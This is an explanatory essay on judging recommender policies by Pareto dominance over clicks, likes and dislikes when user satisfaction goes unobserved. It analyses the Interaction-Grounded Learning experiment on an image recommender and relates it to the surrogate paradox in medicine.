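# Pareto dominance as a test for recommender policies when user satisfaction is not observed

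## Recorded feedback, unobserved satisfaction and the meaning of dominance

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, songs, news stories, pictures) to show a given person. Its operators want people to be satisfied with what they see, but the system cannot measure satisfaction directly. It records only traces of it, such as a click, a like or a dislike, and very often it records nothing. This makes it hard to tell whether a new way of choosing items is better than the old one.

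Pareto dominance, an idea from economics, offers a way to compare two recommender policies without measuring user satisfaction or deciding how many likes make up for a dislike. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every recorded signal and better on at least one, and the test rejects the dominated policy. In many pairs neither policy dominates, so the test doesn't decide between them. People sometimes mistakenly call a policy in such a pair "dominated".

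### One user, one picture, one click

X (formerly Twitter) published code for its feed in January 2026 that gives a fair picture of how a large recommender picks items. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the feed gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and ranks them. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen predicted reactions, all of them on-screen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post.

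A user, Dana, clicks on a photograph of a lighthouse captioned "Guess who used to live here". The system stores her identity, the picture, the time and the click. The stored click is the same whether she loves lighthouses and spends a happy ten minutes reading, is drawn in by the caption and leaves annoyed because the page is padding, or clicks by accident.

*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) uses x for the user, a for the item, y for the feedback signal and r for the latent reward, which is the user's actual satisfaction. The reward r is 1 if the user is satisfied, 0 if she is indifferent or not paying attention, and −1 if she is dissatisfied. The system sees x, a and y, but never r. Interaction-grounded learning means trying to maximise r from feedback whose meaning nobody supplies in advance. The three values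 cannot distinguish mild irritation from fury, but they do distinguish a user who ignored an item from one who was dissatisfied with it.

The emission rate, which is the probability that a user in a given latent state gives a particular signal, links r to y. If Dana presses dislike on one in five of the pictures that annoy her, her emission rate for dislikes when dissatisfied is 0.2. For the other four in five, the system receives a different signal or none.

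### Why clicks are weak evidence and dislikes are scarce

Dana decides whether to click based on a thumbnail and a caption, before she has seen most of what would satisfy or dissatisfy her. Clickbait exploits this. Maghakian and colleagues point to research on the "curiosity gap", the curiosity that a caption creates by withholding something, and they note that people sometimes click on articles they already expect to dislike. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the click-through rate (clicks divided by showings) the field's gold standard but also an imperfect reward, because a system that maximises it will naturally promote clickbait. A recommender that picked at random would show clickbait only as often as it occurs in the catalogue, but the better a recommender gets at maximising clicks, the more clickbait it will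 show.

Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues report in an earlier workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, that every kind of feedback in their production data sometimes occurs by accident, which adds noise. They also describe a common repair for bad clicks, counting a click only if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. This helps less than one would hope, because time on a page also depends on its topic, length and readability, and a confusing article can hold a reader for a long time.

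Likes and dislikes are clearer. Dana has usually seen the picture by the time she presses either button, and each button is labelled with its meaning. But people rarely press them. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of logs from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. Each row records one showing of one video to one user, with the watch time and yes-or-no fields for a like, a dislike, a share, a bookmark, a click on the author and a look at the comments. The 40.8 billion rows contain 1.17 billion likes, about 2.9%, and 11.9 million dislikes, about 0.03%. Dislikes are the rarest of the six responses. At least about 95% of showings drew none of the six.

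Listeners on Yandex's music service use the dislike button more than VK's viewers do. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.3 million likes and 11.6 million dislikes from 4.65 billion listens, or rates of about 1.9% and 0.25%. The sample includes only users with at least ten qualifying actions in the first ten months and at least one afterwards, so the rates may not hold for casual listeners. VK has about 99 likes for every dislike and Yandex fewer than 8, but this gap is not a reliable measure of relative satisfaction, because the two services may put the button in different places or attach different consequences to it. Listeners also sometimes withdraw their likes, and the Yandex sample includes 32.9 million "unlikes", more than a third of the number of likes.

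Some outcomes the operators care about also appear late. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues write in *Impatient Bandits* (2026) that when a recommender aims at long-term satisfaction, the full reward may take several weeks to appear, and the signals available sooner reflect it only imperfectly.

### Policies, metrics and weights

A policy is the rule by which a recommender chooses what to show a given user. It may be random. For example, a policy might show Dana the lighthouse with probability 0.7 and a waterfall with probability 0.3. The workshop paper defines the value of a policy π as V(π) = E[r], the average latent reward over the users who arrive and the items that π picks for them. We can't compute V directly because the data never include r, so we can't compare two policies simply by calculating V for each.

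An operator can compute a set of metrics. Each metric is the rate of one feedback signal under a policy, together with the direction that counts as good, which is up for clicks and likes and down for dislikes. The production baseline is the policy already in use, and companies often publish only the relative lift, which is the new policy's metric divided by the baseline's. If the baseline gets 2 dislikes per thousand showings and a new policy gets 5, the relative lift is 2.5. For dislikes, a lift above 1 means the new policy did worse than the baseline on that metric.

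Many policies come from a contextual bandit, a program that picks one item based on information about the user, observes the reward for that item only, and adjusts its policy. If it shows Dana the lighthouse, it observes her reaction to the lighthouse but not how she would have reacted to the waterfall. In a recommender, someone has to define the reward as a number, and if that number is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the bandit will learn to get clicks.

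The usual alternative is a scalar reward, which is a weighted sum of the signals. If C, L and D are the rates of clicks, likes and dislikes, it has the form w₁C + w₂L − w₃D. X's feed uses a similar sum but weights predicted reactions. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* reports the weights X released in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. One expected "not interested" therefore cancels 86 expected likes.

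Someone chose the weights that make the penalty worth 86 likes, and those weights change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, which discusses Twitter's 2023 code, notes that platforms tweak such weights frequently. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's reading of the public code, follows the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August 2026 through four changes to −55.72. By then a like counted for 0.708, so the penalty had fallen to about 79 likes even though the weight had grown in magnitude. When a team compares policies by a scalar reward, the result depends on all of these choices.

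Every metric is also an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. If the interval for a relative lift includes 1, the data are consistent with no change in the metric.

Dislikes are the most direct sign of dissatisfaction, but they are the hardest feedback to measure precisely because they are rare. At VK's rates, a policy that makes a million showings would collect about 28,700 likes and 290 dislikes. If the showings are treated as independent, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1% either way for the like count and more than 11% for the dislike count.

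### Dominance, and three other verdicts

To define dominance, write each policy's metrics as a list in which more is always better. Dislikes need a minus sign for this:

m(π) = (C(π), L(π), −D(π))

Policy A Pareto-dominates policy B if every entry of m(A) is at least as large as the matching entry of m(B) and at least one is strictly larger. The policies are tied if all three entries are equal, and incomparable if one entry is larger for A and another is larger for B. For any two policies, exactly one of four things is true: A dominates B, B dominates A, they are tied, or they are incomparable.

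Here are four invented policies and a baseline, with rates per thousand showings. We assume for now that the rates have no sampling error.

| Policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes | Verdict against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 20 | 2 | |
| A | 112 | 24 | 2 | Dominates it |
| B | 97 | 20 | 3 | Dominated by it |
| C | 100 | 20 | 2 | Tied with it |
| D | 110 | 24 | 5 | Incomparable with it |

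Policy A has higher click and like rates than the baseline and is no worse on the third rate, so it dominates the baseline. Policy B matches the baseline on likes but is worse on the other two rates, so the baseline dominates it. Policy C might show entirely different pictures from the baseline and still tie with it, because the comparison uses only the three rates.

D causes the confusion because it raises clicks by 10% and likes by 20% but also multiplies dislikes by two and a half. A manager may well refuse to launch D because of the increase in dislikes, and may be right to. But D gets more clicks and likes than the baseline, so the baseline does not dominate it and the two policies are incomparable.

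Rejecting D requires deciding how heavily to weight dislikes. Suppose a click counts for 1 point and a like for 5. Per thousand showings, D then gains 10 points over the baseline from clicks and 20 from likes, but it also receives 3 more dislikes. D therefore scores higher than the baseline if each dislike subtracts less than 10 points, and lower if it subtracts more. Comparing A with the baseline doesn't require choosing weights, because A scores higher under every set of positive weights.

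Policy A nevertheless dominates D, because it has more clicks, the same number of likes and fewer dislikes. Anyone who could launch A would have no reason, on these three metrics, to launch D. Without A, no policy in the table would dominate D. Describing a policy as dominated is therefore incomplete unless the description names the policy that dominates it, and an increase in dislikes alone does not identify that policy.

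A policy is dominated if some particular alternative is at least as good on all three metrics and better on at least one. A policy that has not been shown to improve on the baseline may be dominated, but it may also tie with the baseline, be better on some metrics and worse on others, or have been tested in an experiment too small to tell. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because, if clicks were the only metric, a policy that failed to beat the baseline would have to be equal or worse.

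The name "Pareto" can also mislead because in economics a Pareto improvement leaves no person worse off. Here the policies are compared on metrics averaged over all users, so A can dominate the baseline even if Dana gets worse pictures than before.

Sampling error makes it harder to show that the baseline dominates a policy than to show that it does not. An analyst needs evidence about all three metrics at once to establish dominance, but one metric on which the policy is truly ahead is enough to rule it out. In many cases, the intervals are too wide to support either conclusion.

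Maghakian and colleagues tested their learners on an image recommender at Microsoft and called one learner's policy "Pareto-dominated due to an increase in dislikes". By the definition above, the increase means that the policy does not dominate the baseline. The baseline dominates the policy only if the policy's clicks and likes are also no higher than the baseline's.

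## The production test: an image recommender judged by clicks, likes and dislikes

The image recommender serves hundreds of millions of users. Maghakian and colleagues don't name the product in their conference paper, but Microsoft Research identifies it as Windows Spotlight. A user can click on a picture, like it, dislike it or do nothing, and the system records only one of these responses per showing. The data cover millions of showings over a period of days. Each user appears in the evaluation only once, so it could include Dana's reaction to the lighthouse but not to later pictures.

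The production baseline is a contextual bandit with a hand-engineered reward that combines several signals. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), an article by two of the researchers, describes this reward as non-intuitive and the result of many years of costly trial and error by engineers and data scientists. Maghakian and colleagues report in their earlier workshop paper that it came from about ten times as much historical data as they used. The two new learners, IGL-P(2) and IGL-P(3), had no access to this reward and had to infer satisfaction from the feedback, so matching the baseline would have been a good result.

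IGL-P(2) assumes that a user is either satisfied or not. IGL-P(3) adds a separate state for dissatisfaction and requires designers to mark some feedback as negative in advance. In their simulations of a recommender with clicks, likes and dislikes, the researchers marked dislikes as negative. If they did the same for Spotlight, they gave IGL-P(3), but not IGL-P(2), the meaning of one of the three metrics that would decide the comparison.

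According to *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024), the algorithm has no theoretical guarantees, so the case for it depends on experiments. Spotlight is the only experiment that uses individual users' recorded reactions to a real recommender. Outsiders can't rerun it because the code released with *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023) covers the simulations but not the production test.

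### Logged data or a live deployment

In the evaluation setup of the conference paper, Maghakian and colleagues write that the test's users come from "the logged production data". In the closing discussion, they call the test a real-world experiment "deployed in an image recommendation product".

In a live deployment, the new policy picks a picture for Dana and the system records her reaction. A log contains only her reactions to pictures the old policy picked, so if the new policy would have shown her a different picture, we don't know how she would have reacted.

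The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each logged reaction by the new policy's probability of showing that picture divided by the old policy's. If the old policy showed the lighthouse with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.4, each reaction to the lighthouse counts four times. If the new policy would show it with probability 0.05, each reaction counts half. The estimates are right on average as long as the old policy gave some chance to every picture that the new policy might pick. Weighting also adds noise, because a single dislike with a weight of 4 moves the estimate as much as four ordinary dislikes.

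The published algorithm can learn from its own choices or from a log of another policy's choices, and it uses importance weighting during training. Maghakian and colleagues don't say how they calculated the final metrics. They seem more likely to have used logged data, since the word "deployed" appears only in summaries and their conference poster again describes the evaluation as using "production data". If so, the researchers did not observe how Spotlight's users responded to a feed chosen by IGL-P(3).

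### The verdict on the two-state learner

The researchers report each learner's relative lift over the production baseline, with bootstrap 95% confidence intervals. To compute one, an analyst repeatedly draws a new sample from the recorded showings, with replacement, recalculates the lift each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results.

| Policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
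| Production baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IGL-P(2) | 1.005 (0.926 to 1.091) | 0.949 (0.914 to 0.988) | 1.337 (1.141 to 1.557) |
| IGL-P(3) | 1.067 (0.999 to 1.152) | 1.029 (0.985 to 1.054) | 1.072 (0.751 to 1.274) |

IGL-P(2) did badly, with 33.7% more dislikes and 5.1% fewer likes than the baseline, and neither interval includes 1. But Maghakian and colleagues don't name the policy they say dominates it, and whether it is dominated depends on which policy they meant.

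The production baseline does better than IGL-P(2) on likes and dislikes, but IGL-P(2) gets 0.5% more clicks, so neither policy Pareto-dominates the other on the point estimates.

IGL-P(2)'s lead in clicks is only half a percent, and the interval around it runs from 7.4% fewer clicks to 9.1% more. If the true click rates are equal, or if IGL-P(2)'s is lower, the baseline dominates. A team could also agree in advance to ignore click gains below, say, 1%, and the baseline would then dominate on the point estimates. But the data don't rule out a 9% gain in clicks, which few product teams would treat as a tie.

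Under most scalar rewards, IGL-P(2)'s lead in clicks would not make up for its worse results on likes and dislikes. The researchers publish only lifts, so take the invented baseline from the earlier table, with 100 clicks, 20 likes and 2 dislikes per thousand showings. IGL-P(2) would gain 0.5 clicks, lose about 1 like and receive about 0.7 more dislikes. It would score higher than the baseline only if a click counted for more than two likes, even before subtracting anything for the dislikes. Most people would reject the policy on those numbers, but, as with policy D, they would have to weight the metrics to do so.

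The other candidate is IGL-P(3), which has more clicks, more likes and fewer dislikes than IGL-P(2). It dominates IGL-P(2) on the point estimates, so the published verdict is correct if the researchers meant this comparison.

The evidence for that dominance is stronger for likes than for clicks or dislikes. The two learners' intervals overlap on all three metrics, though only barely for likes. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, especially when both lifts share a baseline. An interval for the ratio of IGL-P(3)'s rate to IGL-P(2)'s would be a better test, but the researchers don't give one. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two learners' errors as independent, puts IGL-P(3)'s lead at about three standard errors for likes, one and a half for dislikes and one for clicks (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation).

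The phrase "due to an increase in dislikes" only partly explains why IGL-P(2) is dominated. The baseline would still dominate it if the two had received equally many dislikes, because clicks are tied and IGL-P(2) has fewer likes. Dislikes do matter in the comparison with IGL-P(3). If IGL-P(2)'s lift for dislikes had been 1 instead of 1.337, it would have beaten IGL-P(3)'s 1.072 on that metric, and neither learner would have dominated the other. IGL-P(3)'s dominance also depends on its lead in clicks and likes.

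### Does the three-state learner equal the baseline?

By point estimates, IGL-P(3) received 6.7% more clicks, 2.9% more likes and 7.2% more dislikes than the baseline. The first two changes are good and the third is bad, so on these estimates neither policy Pareto-dominates the other.

Maghakian and colleagues call IGL-P(3) "equivalent" to the baseline, presumably because all three intervals include 1. That shows only that the test did not detect a difference. The interval for dislikes runs from 24.9% fewer to 27.4% more, so IGL-P(3) could have increased dislikes by a quarter, in which case the two policies would not be equivalent.

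For the same reason, the test gives limited support to the claim that IGL-P(3) avoids IGL-P(2)'s problem with dislikes. A true increase of 20% in dislikes would fit inside both learners' intervals. If the system just counted dislikes under each policy, an interval as wide as IGL-P(3)'s would mean roughly 110 dislikes per policy, so either dislikes are very scarce on Spotlight or importance weighting has added a lot of noise.

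### What changed after the workshop

In their September 2022 workshop paper, Maghakian and colleagues published the same figures for both learners without mentioning dominance. They wrote that IGL-P(2) did worse on "explicit feedback signals", with dramatically more dislikes and fewer likes.

This narrower statement fits the data better. Without clicks, the baseline beats IGL-P(2) on both likes and dislikes, and both intervals exclude 1. One could reasonably leave clicks out because they are the most ambiguous of the three signals, but the researchers said in the same paper that they wanted more clicks as well as more likes and fewer dislikes. Dropping a metric after seeing the results makes dominance easier to find, so a team that distrusts clicks should exclude them beforehand.

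The workshop paper also describes IGL-P(3) differently, as a learner that "directionally improves" on the hand-engineered reward. That is true of clicks and likes, but the point estimate for dislikes was worse. The conference version reports the same numbers but describes the two as equivalent.

The researchers also acknowledged in the workshop paper that evaluating such a learner without the true reward was an open challenge, particularly where users give no explicit feedback. They suggested looking at long-term outcomes with an obvious meaning, such as subscription renewals, and speculated that the inferred reward might predict these better than raw feedback counts do. The Spotlight test doesn't examine this, and the discussion in the conference paper covers other limitations, such as users who express the same opinion differently for different kinds of content.

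### A clearer case, with an unclear baseline

The conference paper adds a comparison between IGL-P(3) and CB-Click, a contextual bandit that treats a click as the reward.

| Policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P(3) | 1.010 (1.000 to 1.020) | 1.026 (1.006 to 1.049) | 0.918 (0.890 to 0.955) |
| CB-Click | 0.979 (0.968 to 0.990) | 0.959 (0.935 to 0.977) | 1.311 (1.234 to 1.348) |

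IGL-P(3) does better than CB-Click on all three metrics, and their intervals don't overlap on any of them, which is good evidence of dominance. If both rows use the same baseline, dividing one by the other removes it, and IGL-P(3) has about 3.2% more clicks, 7.0% more likes and 30% fewer dislikes than CB-Click.

The caption, however, describes these figures as lifts over a policy that uses clicks as its reward, which is CB-Click itself. A policy's lift over itself is always 1, but CB-Click's row contains no 1s, so at least that row must use a different baseline.

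The baseline is most likely the production policy. On their poster, Maghakian and colleagues print the same three IGL-P figures and label them as lifts over production. In a footnote to the conference paper, they explain that IGL-P(3)'s results in the two comparisons need not match because compliance limits forced them to use different dates. This also suggests a production baseline, since readers would expect the results to match only if both comparisons shared a baseline.

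On this reading, IGL-P(3) dominates both the production policy and CB-Click, at least on the point estimates. It has 1.0% more clicks, 2.6% more likes and 8.2% fewer dislikes than the production policy. The intervals for likes and dislikes exclude 1, while the one for clicks begins at 1.000 after rounding. The production policy also dominates CB-Click, whose intervals are below 1 for clicks and likes and above 1 for dislikes. CB-Click is a much better example than IGL-P(2) of a policy that the baseline dominates.

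Suppose instead that the caption is right about IGL-P(3)'s row and that only CB-Click's row uses production as its baseline. IGL-P(3) would still dominate CB-Click, though by less, with 1.0% more clicks, 2.6% more likes and 8.2% fewer dislikes. To compare IGL-P(3) with production, we would multiply the two rows, which gives 1.1% fewer clicks, 1.6% fewer likes and 20% more dislikes. Production would then dominate IGL-P(3), so the result of that comparison depends on whether the caption is right about IGL-P(3)'s row.

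The researchers' other accounts are consistent with the poster's label. In their conference slides, Maghakian and colleagues report that the learner matched production on positive signals and outperformed it on negative ones, and AIhub repeats this claim. Microsoft Research makes the stronger claim that the method outperforms the hand-engineered baseline. The CB-Click comparison supports these claims if production is the baseline. The earlier comparison doesn't, because IGL-P(3) and production were statistically indistinguishable on every metric.

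The two sets of results come from different dates, so combining them is risky. IGL-P(3)'s lift for dislikes went from 1.072 to 0.918, which could easily be chance, since the later interval lies entirely inside the earlier one. The change in the intervals' widths is harder to explain. The intervals for clicks and dislikes are about eight times narrower in the CB-Click comparison, but the interval for likes is only 1.6 times narrower. More data alone should have narrowed all three by a similar factor, so the pictures, the users' habits or the method of calculation may also have changed.

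Maghakian and colleagues also argue that any improvement over production implies an improvement over every bandit that optimises for clicks, because production dominates such bandits. This is true if the improvement is itself dominance, since if IGL-P(3) dominates production and production dominates CB-Click, then IGL-P(3) dominates CB-Click. But it doesn't hold for an improvement on a single metric, because a policy with slightly more clicks than production would also have more clicks than CB-Click but could have far more dislikes than either. In the workshop paper, they had claimed only that production gets more clicks and more likes than a policy trained on either signal alone, which doesn't cover dislikes.

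### When a like replaces a click

Spotlight records only one response per showing, and this affects every comparison above. If C, L, D and N are the rates of clicks, likes, dislikes and no feedback, then

C + L + D + N = 1

A showing can't produce both a like and a click. Suppose a new policy, E, shows pictures that people enjoy so much that they press like instead of clicking. Relative to the invented baseline, 10 clicks per thousand showings become likes.

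| Policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 20 | 2 | 878 |
| E | 90 | 30 | 2 | 878 |

Likes are up by half, but clicks are down by a tenth, so E and the baseline are incomparable. A policy that turned 10 likes into clicks would also be incomparable with the baseline, even though we would probably think it worse. A policy that only moves people between clicking and liking can neither dominate the baseline nor be dominated by it. A policy that dominates the baseline must get at least as many clicks and likes in total, so its combined rate of dislikes and silence can't be higher than the baseline's.

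The result for E would change if the system recorded clicks and likes separately, as VK's logs do. If the 10 extra people who press like also click, E has 100 clicks, 30 likes and 2 dislikes, so it dominates the baseline, even though users enjoyed the same pictures in both cases.

The same effect could account for IGL-P(2)'s small lead in clicks. Compared with the invented baseline, it gains half a click and loses about one like per thousand showings, so every extra click could come from a showing that would otherwise have earned a like. The half-percent lead in clicks that prevents the baseline from dominating IGL-P(2) might then reflect weaker approval. We can't tell from the totals whether this happened, and the lead may be due to chance alone.

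CB-Click is rewarded only for clicks, and on Spotlight a like means that there was no click. A like therefore earns it the same reward as a dislike or no response, so training steers it away from pictures that people like without clicking on them. This way of recording feedback may explain some of its shortfall in likes. Its shortfall in clicks is harder to explain, because it was trained to get clicks, and IGL-P(3) got more clicks as well as more likes. On a service that can record both a click and a like for the same picture, a policy trained on clicks would still be rewarded when Dana did both, and it might not fall so far behind on likes.

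## What dominance implies about the unobserved reward

Whether Policy E dominated the baseline depended on how the system recorded likes, even though users enjoyed the same pictures in both cases. Dominance is a relation between recorded rates, so we can infer something about satisfaction from it only if we make an assumption about how those rates relate to satisfaction.

### When reward is a weighted sum of the metrics

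Suppose that the latent reward of a policy π is a weighted sum of its k metrics, each written so that more is better:

V(π) = w₁m₁(π) + w₂m₂(π) + … + wₖmₖ(π)

We don't know the weights, only that none of them is negative. Policy A is at least as good as policy B under every such set of weights exactly when A is at least as good on every metric.

To prove this, subtract one policy's reward from the other's:

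V(A) − V(B) = w₁[m₁(A) − m₁(B)] + … + wₖ[mₖ(A) − mₖ(B)]

If A is at least as good as B on every metric, every bracket is zero or more, so the sum is too. A's reward is strictly higher if any metric on which A leads has a positive weight. If A is worse on one metric, say dislikes, then B has the higher reward when all the weight is on dislikes. B still has the higher reward when the other metrics have tiny positive weights, as long as the weight on dislikes is large enough.

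The first half of the proof works for any formula in which reward never falls when a metric improves, so it doesn't need a weighted sum.

Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio*, prove a related result about scoring text-processing software. They call dominance "unanimous improvement" and show that it is the only rule that respects dominance and never contradicts any choice of weights. Ranking every pair of policies therefore requires choosing weights. Calling incomparable policies tied does not produce a consistent ranking, as their counterexample shows. System A scores 0.5 on both of two metrics, B scores 0.6 and 0.4, and C scores 0.45 on both. B would tie with A and C would tie with B, so C should tie with A, but A beats C on both metrics.

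A weighted sum is a reasonable model of satisfaction in some cases. On Spotlight, each showing ends in a click, a like, a dislike or silence. Let q_C, q_L, q_D and q_N be the average reward on showings that end in each of these ways. Since the four rates add up to 1,

V = q_N + (q_C − q_N)C + (q_L − q_N)L − (q_N − q_D)D

If the four averages are the same under both policies, this is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant cancels when we compare policies. The weights are non-negative if, on average, people who click or like are at least as satisfied as people who do nothing, and people who dislike are no more satisfied than those who do nothing.

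The sign of the weight on clicks is the most doubtful. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study of online news in which users clicked 15% of the time on articles they strongly disliked. If enough clicks are like this, people who click are less satisfied on average than people who don't respond. The weight on clicks is then negative, and a policy can dominate another by getting more clicks while lowering satisfaction.

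### Lifts and base rates

Dividing both policies' rates by the same baseline rate doesn't change which is larger, so we can check dominance from relative lifts alone. To calculate the change in a scalar reward, we also need the baseline rates.

Suppose a policy increases likes by 3% and dislikes by 7%. At the rates in VK's video logs, that means about 86 more likes and 2 more dislikes per 100,000 showings, so the scalar reward falls only if one dislike outweighs about 42 likes. At the rates in Yandex's music logs, it means about 58 more likes and 17 more dislikes, so the reward falls if one dislike outweighs about 3.3 likes. A team that gives likes and dislikes the same relative weights on both services could therefore accept the policy on VK and reject it on Yandex. Under Pareto dominance, the policy is incomparable with the baseline on both.

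### What a mixed change leaves open

To decide whether a mixed change is an improvement, we need to know the base rates and also how many satisfied and dissatisfied users each like and dislike represents.

Suppose that only satisfied users press like and only dissatisfied users press dislike. Let e_L be the probability that a satisfied user presses like and e_D the probability that a dissatisfied user presses dislike, and assume for now that both rates are the same for everyone and under both policies. If a share S of showings satisfy the user and a share U dissatisfy her, the like rate is L = e_L × S and the dislike rate is D = e_D × U. The average reward is S − U, so

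V = L/e_L − D/e_D

and the change in reward from one policy to another is

ΔV = ΔL/e_L − ΔD/e_D

With an emission rate of 10%, each recorded like stands for ten satisfied users.

In an invented example, likes rise from 1.00% to 1.03% of showings and dislikes rise from 0.50% to 0.535%. These proportional changes are close to those of IGL-P(3) in its first comparison with production. The table gives the change in reward for two possible emission rates for dislikes, with the rate for likes fixed at 10%.

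| | Dislike emission rate 10% | Dislike emission rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 10.0% to 10.3% | 10.0% to 10.3% |
| Dissatisfied | 5.00% to 5.35% | 2.50% to 2.675% |
| Average reward, in points | 5.00 to 4.95 | 7.50 to 7.625 |
| Change in reward, in points | −0.05 | +0.125 |

A point here is one hundredth of the reward scale, or one more satisfied user per hundred showings. The new policy is worse if dissatisfied users press dislike one time in ten, and better if they press it one time in five. The two policies are equally good when dissatisfied users press dislike at 7/6 of the rate at which satisfied users press like, or about 11.7% of the time.

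More data wouldn't distinguish the two columns, because both produce exactly the same like and dislike rates. The logs rule out some emission rates, since the satisfied and dissatisfied shares can't add up to more than 100%, but the shares in both columns add up to far less. An analyst would have to learn the emission rates some other way, for example from a signal whose meaning is already known.

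The problem extends beyond likes and dislikes. Maghakian and colleagues cite an earlier proof that interaction-grounded learning can't succeed without some assumption linking feedback to reward. To derive their own algorithm, they assume that each kind of feedback from a given user reveals her latent state with certainty. That can't be true of Dana if she sometimes gives no response when she is satisfied and sometimes when she is indifferent.

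### When some users press like more readily than others

Dominance avoids the problem of mixed changes, where some metrics improve and others worsen, by leaving those cases undecided. But even when every metric improves or stays the same, average satisfaction can fall if emission rates differ between users.

Maghakian and colleagues assume that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way for all items, but allow this to vary between users. Two studies they cite support allowing for this variation. In one, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. In the other, men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube.

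Suppose half of a service's users are outspoken and press like on 50% of the pictures that satisfy them. The other half, including Dana, are quiet and press like on only 5%. A new policy satisfies outspoken users slightly more often and quiet users much less often.

| | Like rate when satisfied | Showings that satisfy | Showings that earn a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outspoken half | 50% | 10% to 12% | 5.0% to 6.0% |
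| Quiet half | 5% | 20% to 12% | 1.0% to 0.6% |
| Everyone | | 15% to 12% | 3.0% to 3.3% |

The new policy gets 10% more likes, so it dominates the old one if clicks and dislikes don't change. But it satisfies users on 12% of showings instead of 15%, so it is worse by a fifth. A larger experiment would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer, because the error doesn't come from sampling.

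We can write down when this happens. Let e be a user's like rate when satisfied and Δs the change in her probability of being satisfied. The change in the overall like rate is then

ΔL = (average e) × (average Δs) + Cov(e, Δs)

The covariance (Cov) is positive when satisfaction changes more favourably for users who press like readily than for users who rarely do. In the example, the first term is 0.275 × −3, or −0.825 points, and the covariance is +1.125 points, so likes rise by 0.3 points. The covariance is zero if everyone presses like equally readily or if the new policy changes everyone's satisfaction by the same amount. The change in likes also has the right sign if no group becomes less satisfied, because then neither likes nor average satisfaction can fall.

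Such a pattern can arise in practice because a real learner applies what it learns from one user to others. If it is rewarded for likes, a satisfied outspoken user produces ten times as much reward as a satisfied quiet one, so the learner will tend to favour outspoken users' tastes wherever it can't tell the two groups apart. A learner that could tailor its choices perfectly to each person would gain nothing by showing Dana worse pictures, since she would then give even fewer likes.

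An analyst who knows which group each user belongs to can compare the policies within each group. Likes from quiet users fall from 1.0% to 0.6%, so the new policy no longer looks better in every comparison. But usually nobody has labelled users as outspoken or quiet, and age or gender would only partly separate the two groups.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they judge a treatment by a quick measurement, called a surrogate end point, instead of the outcome they care about. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so it won approval. Follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

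*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) uses the name "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome, even though improving the surrogate is beneficial in itself. It shows that surrogates can satisfy several established criteria and still produce the paradox. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes a version based on correlation, in which the treatment worsens the outcome even though it improves the surrogate and the surrogate is strongly correlated with the outcome.

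For a recommender, the new policy is the treatment, the like rate is the surrogate, and satisfaction is the outcome. The example of outspoken and quiet users fits the correlation version better, because a like results from satisfaction and doesn't increase it.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, taken from Parast and colleagues' work in 2024, that together rule out the paradox. For a single signal such as likes, they amount to the following:

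- People who press like are at least as satisfied as people who don't.
- The new policy gets at least as many likes as the old one.
- Among people who gave the same response, those under the new policy are at least as satisfied as those under the old one.

In the example, everyone who presses like is satisfied, and likes go up, so the drop in satisfaction must come from showings that get no like. Under the old policy, 97 of every 100 showings get no like, and 12 of those 97 (12.4%) still satisfy the user. Under the new policy, 8.7 of 96.7 do (9.0%). The third condition therefore fails, but an operator can't tell this from the logs because they don't record whether users who didn't press like were satisfied.

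Statisticians have looked for conditions that are easier to check. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes criteria that use only observed data. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Hsiao and colleagues have since studied what happens when assumptions carried over from one study to another are somewhat wrong. These methods are more promising in medicine, where researchers can sometimes record the surrogate and the outcome for the same patients, than on Spotlight, which records only surrogates.

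Averages can also hide harm to particular people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people's outcomes even when it worsens nobody's surrogate and the surrogate harms nobody's outcome. For example, if Dana never presses like, a new policy can't reduce her likes, however bad the pictures it shows her.

Luo, Cai and Geng (2019) note in *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates* that earlier attempts to avoid the surrogate paradox used a single surrogate that blocks the path from the treatment to the outcome, meaning roughly that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Likes, clicks and dislikes can't do this, even together, because they come after the user has been satisfied or annoyed.

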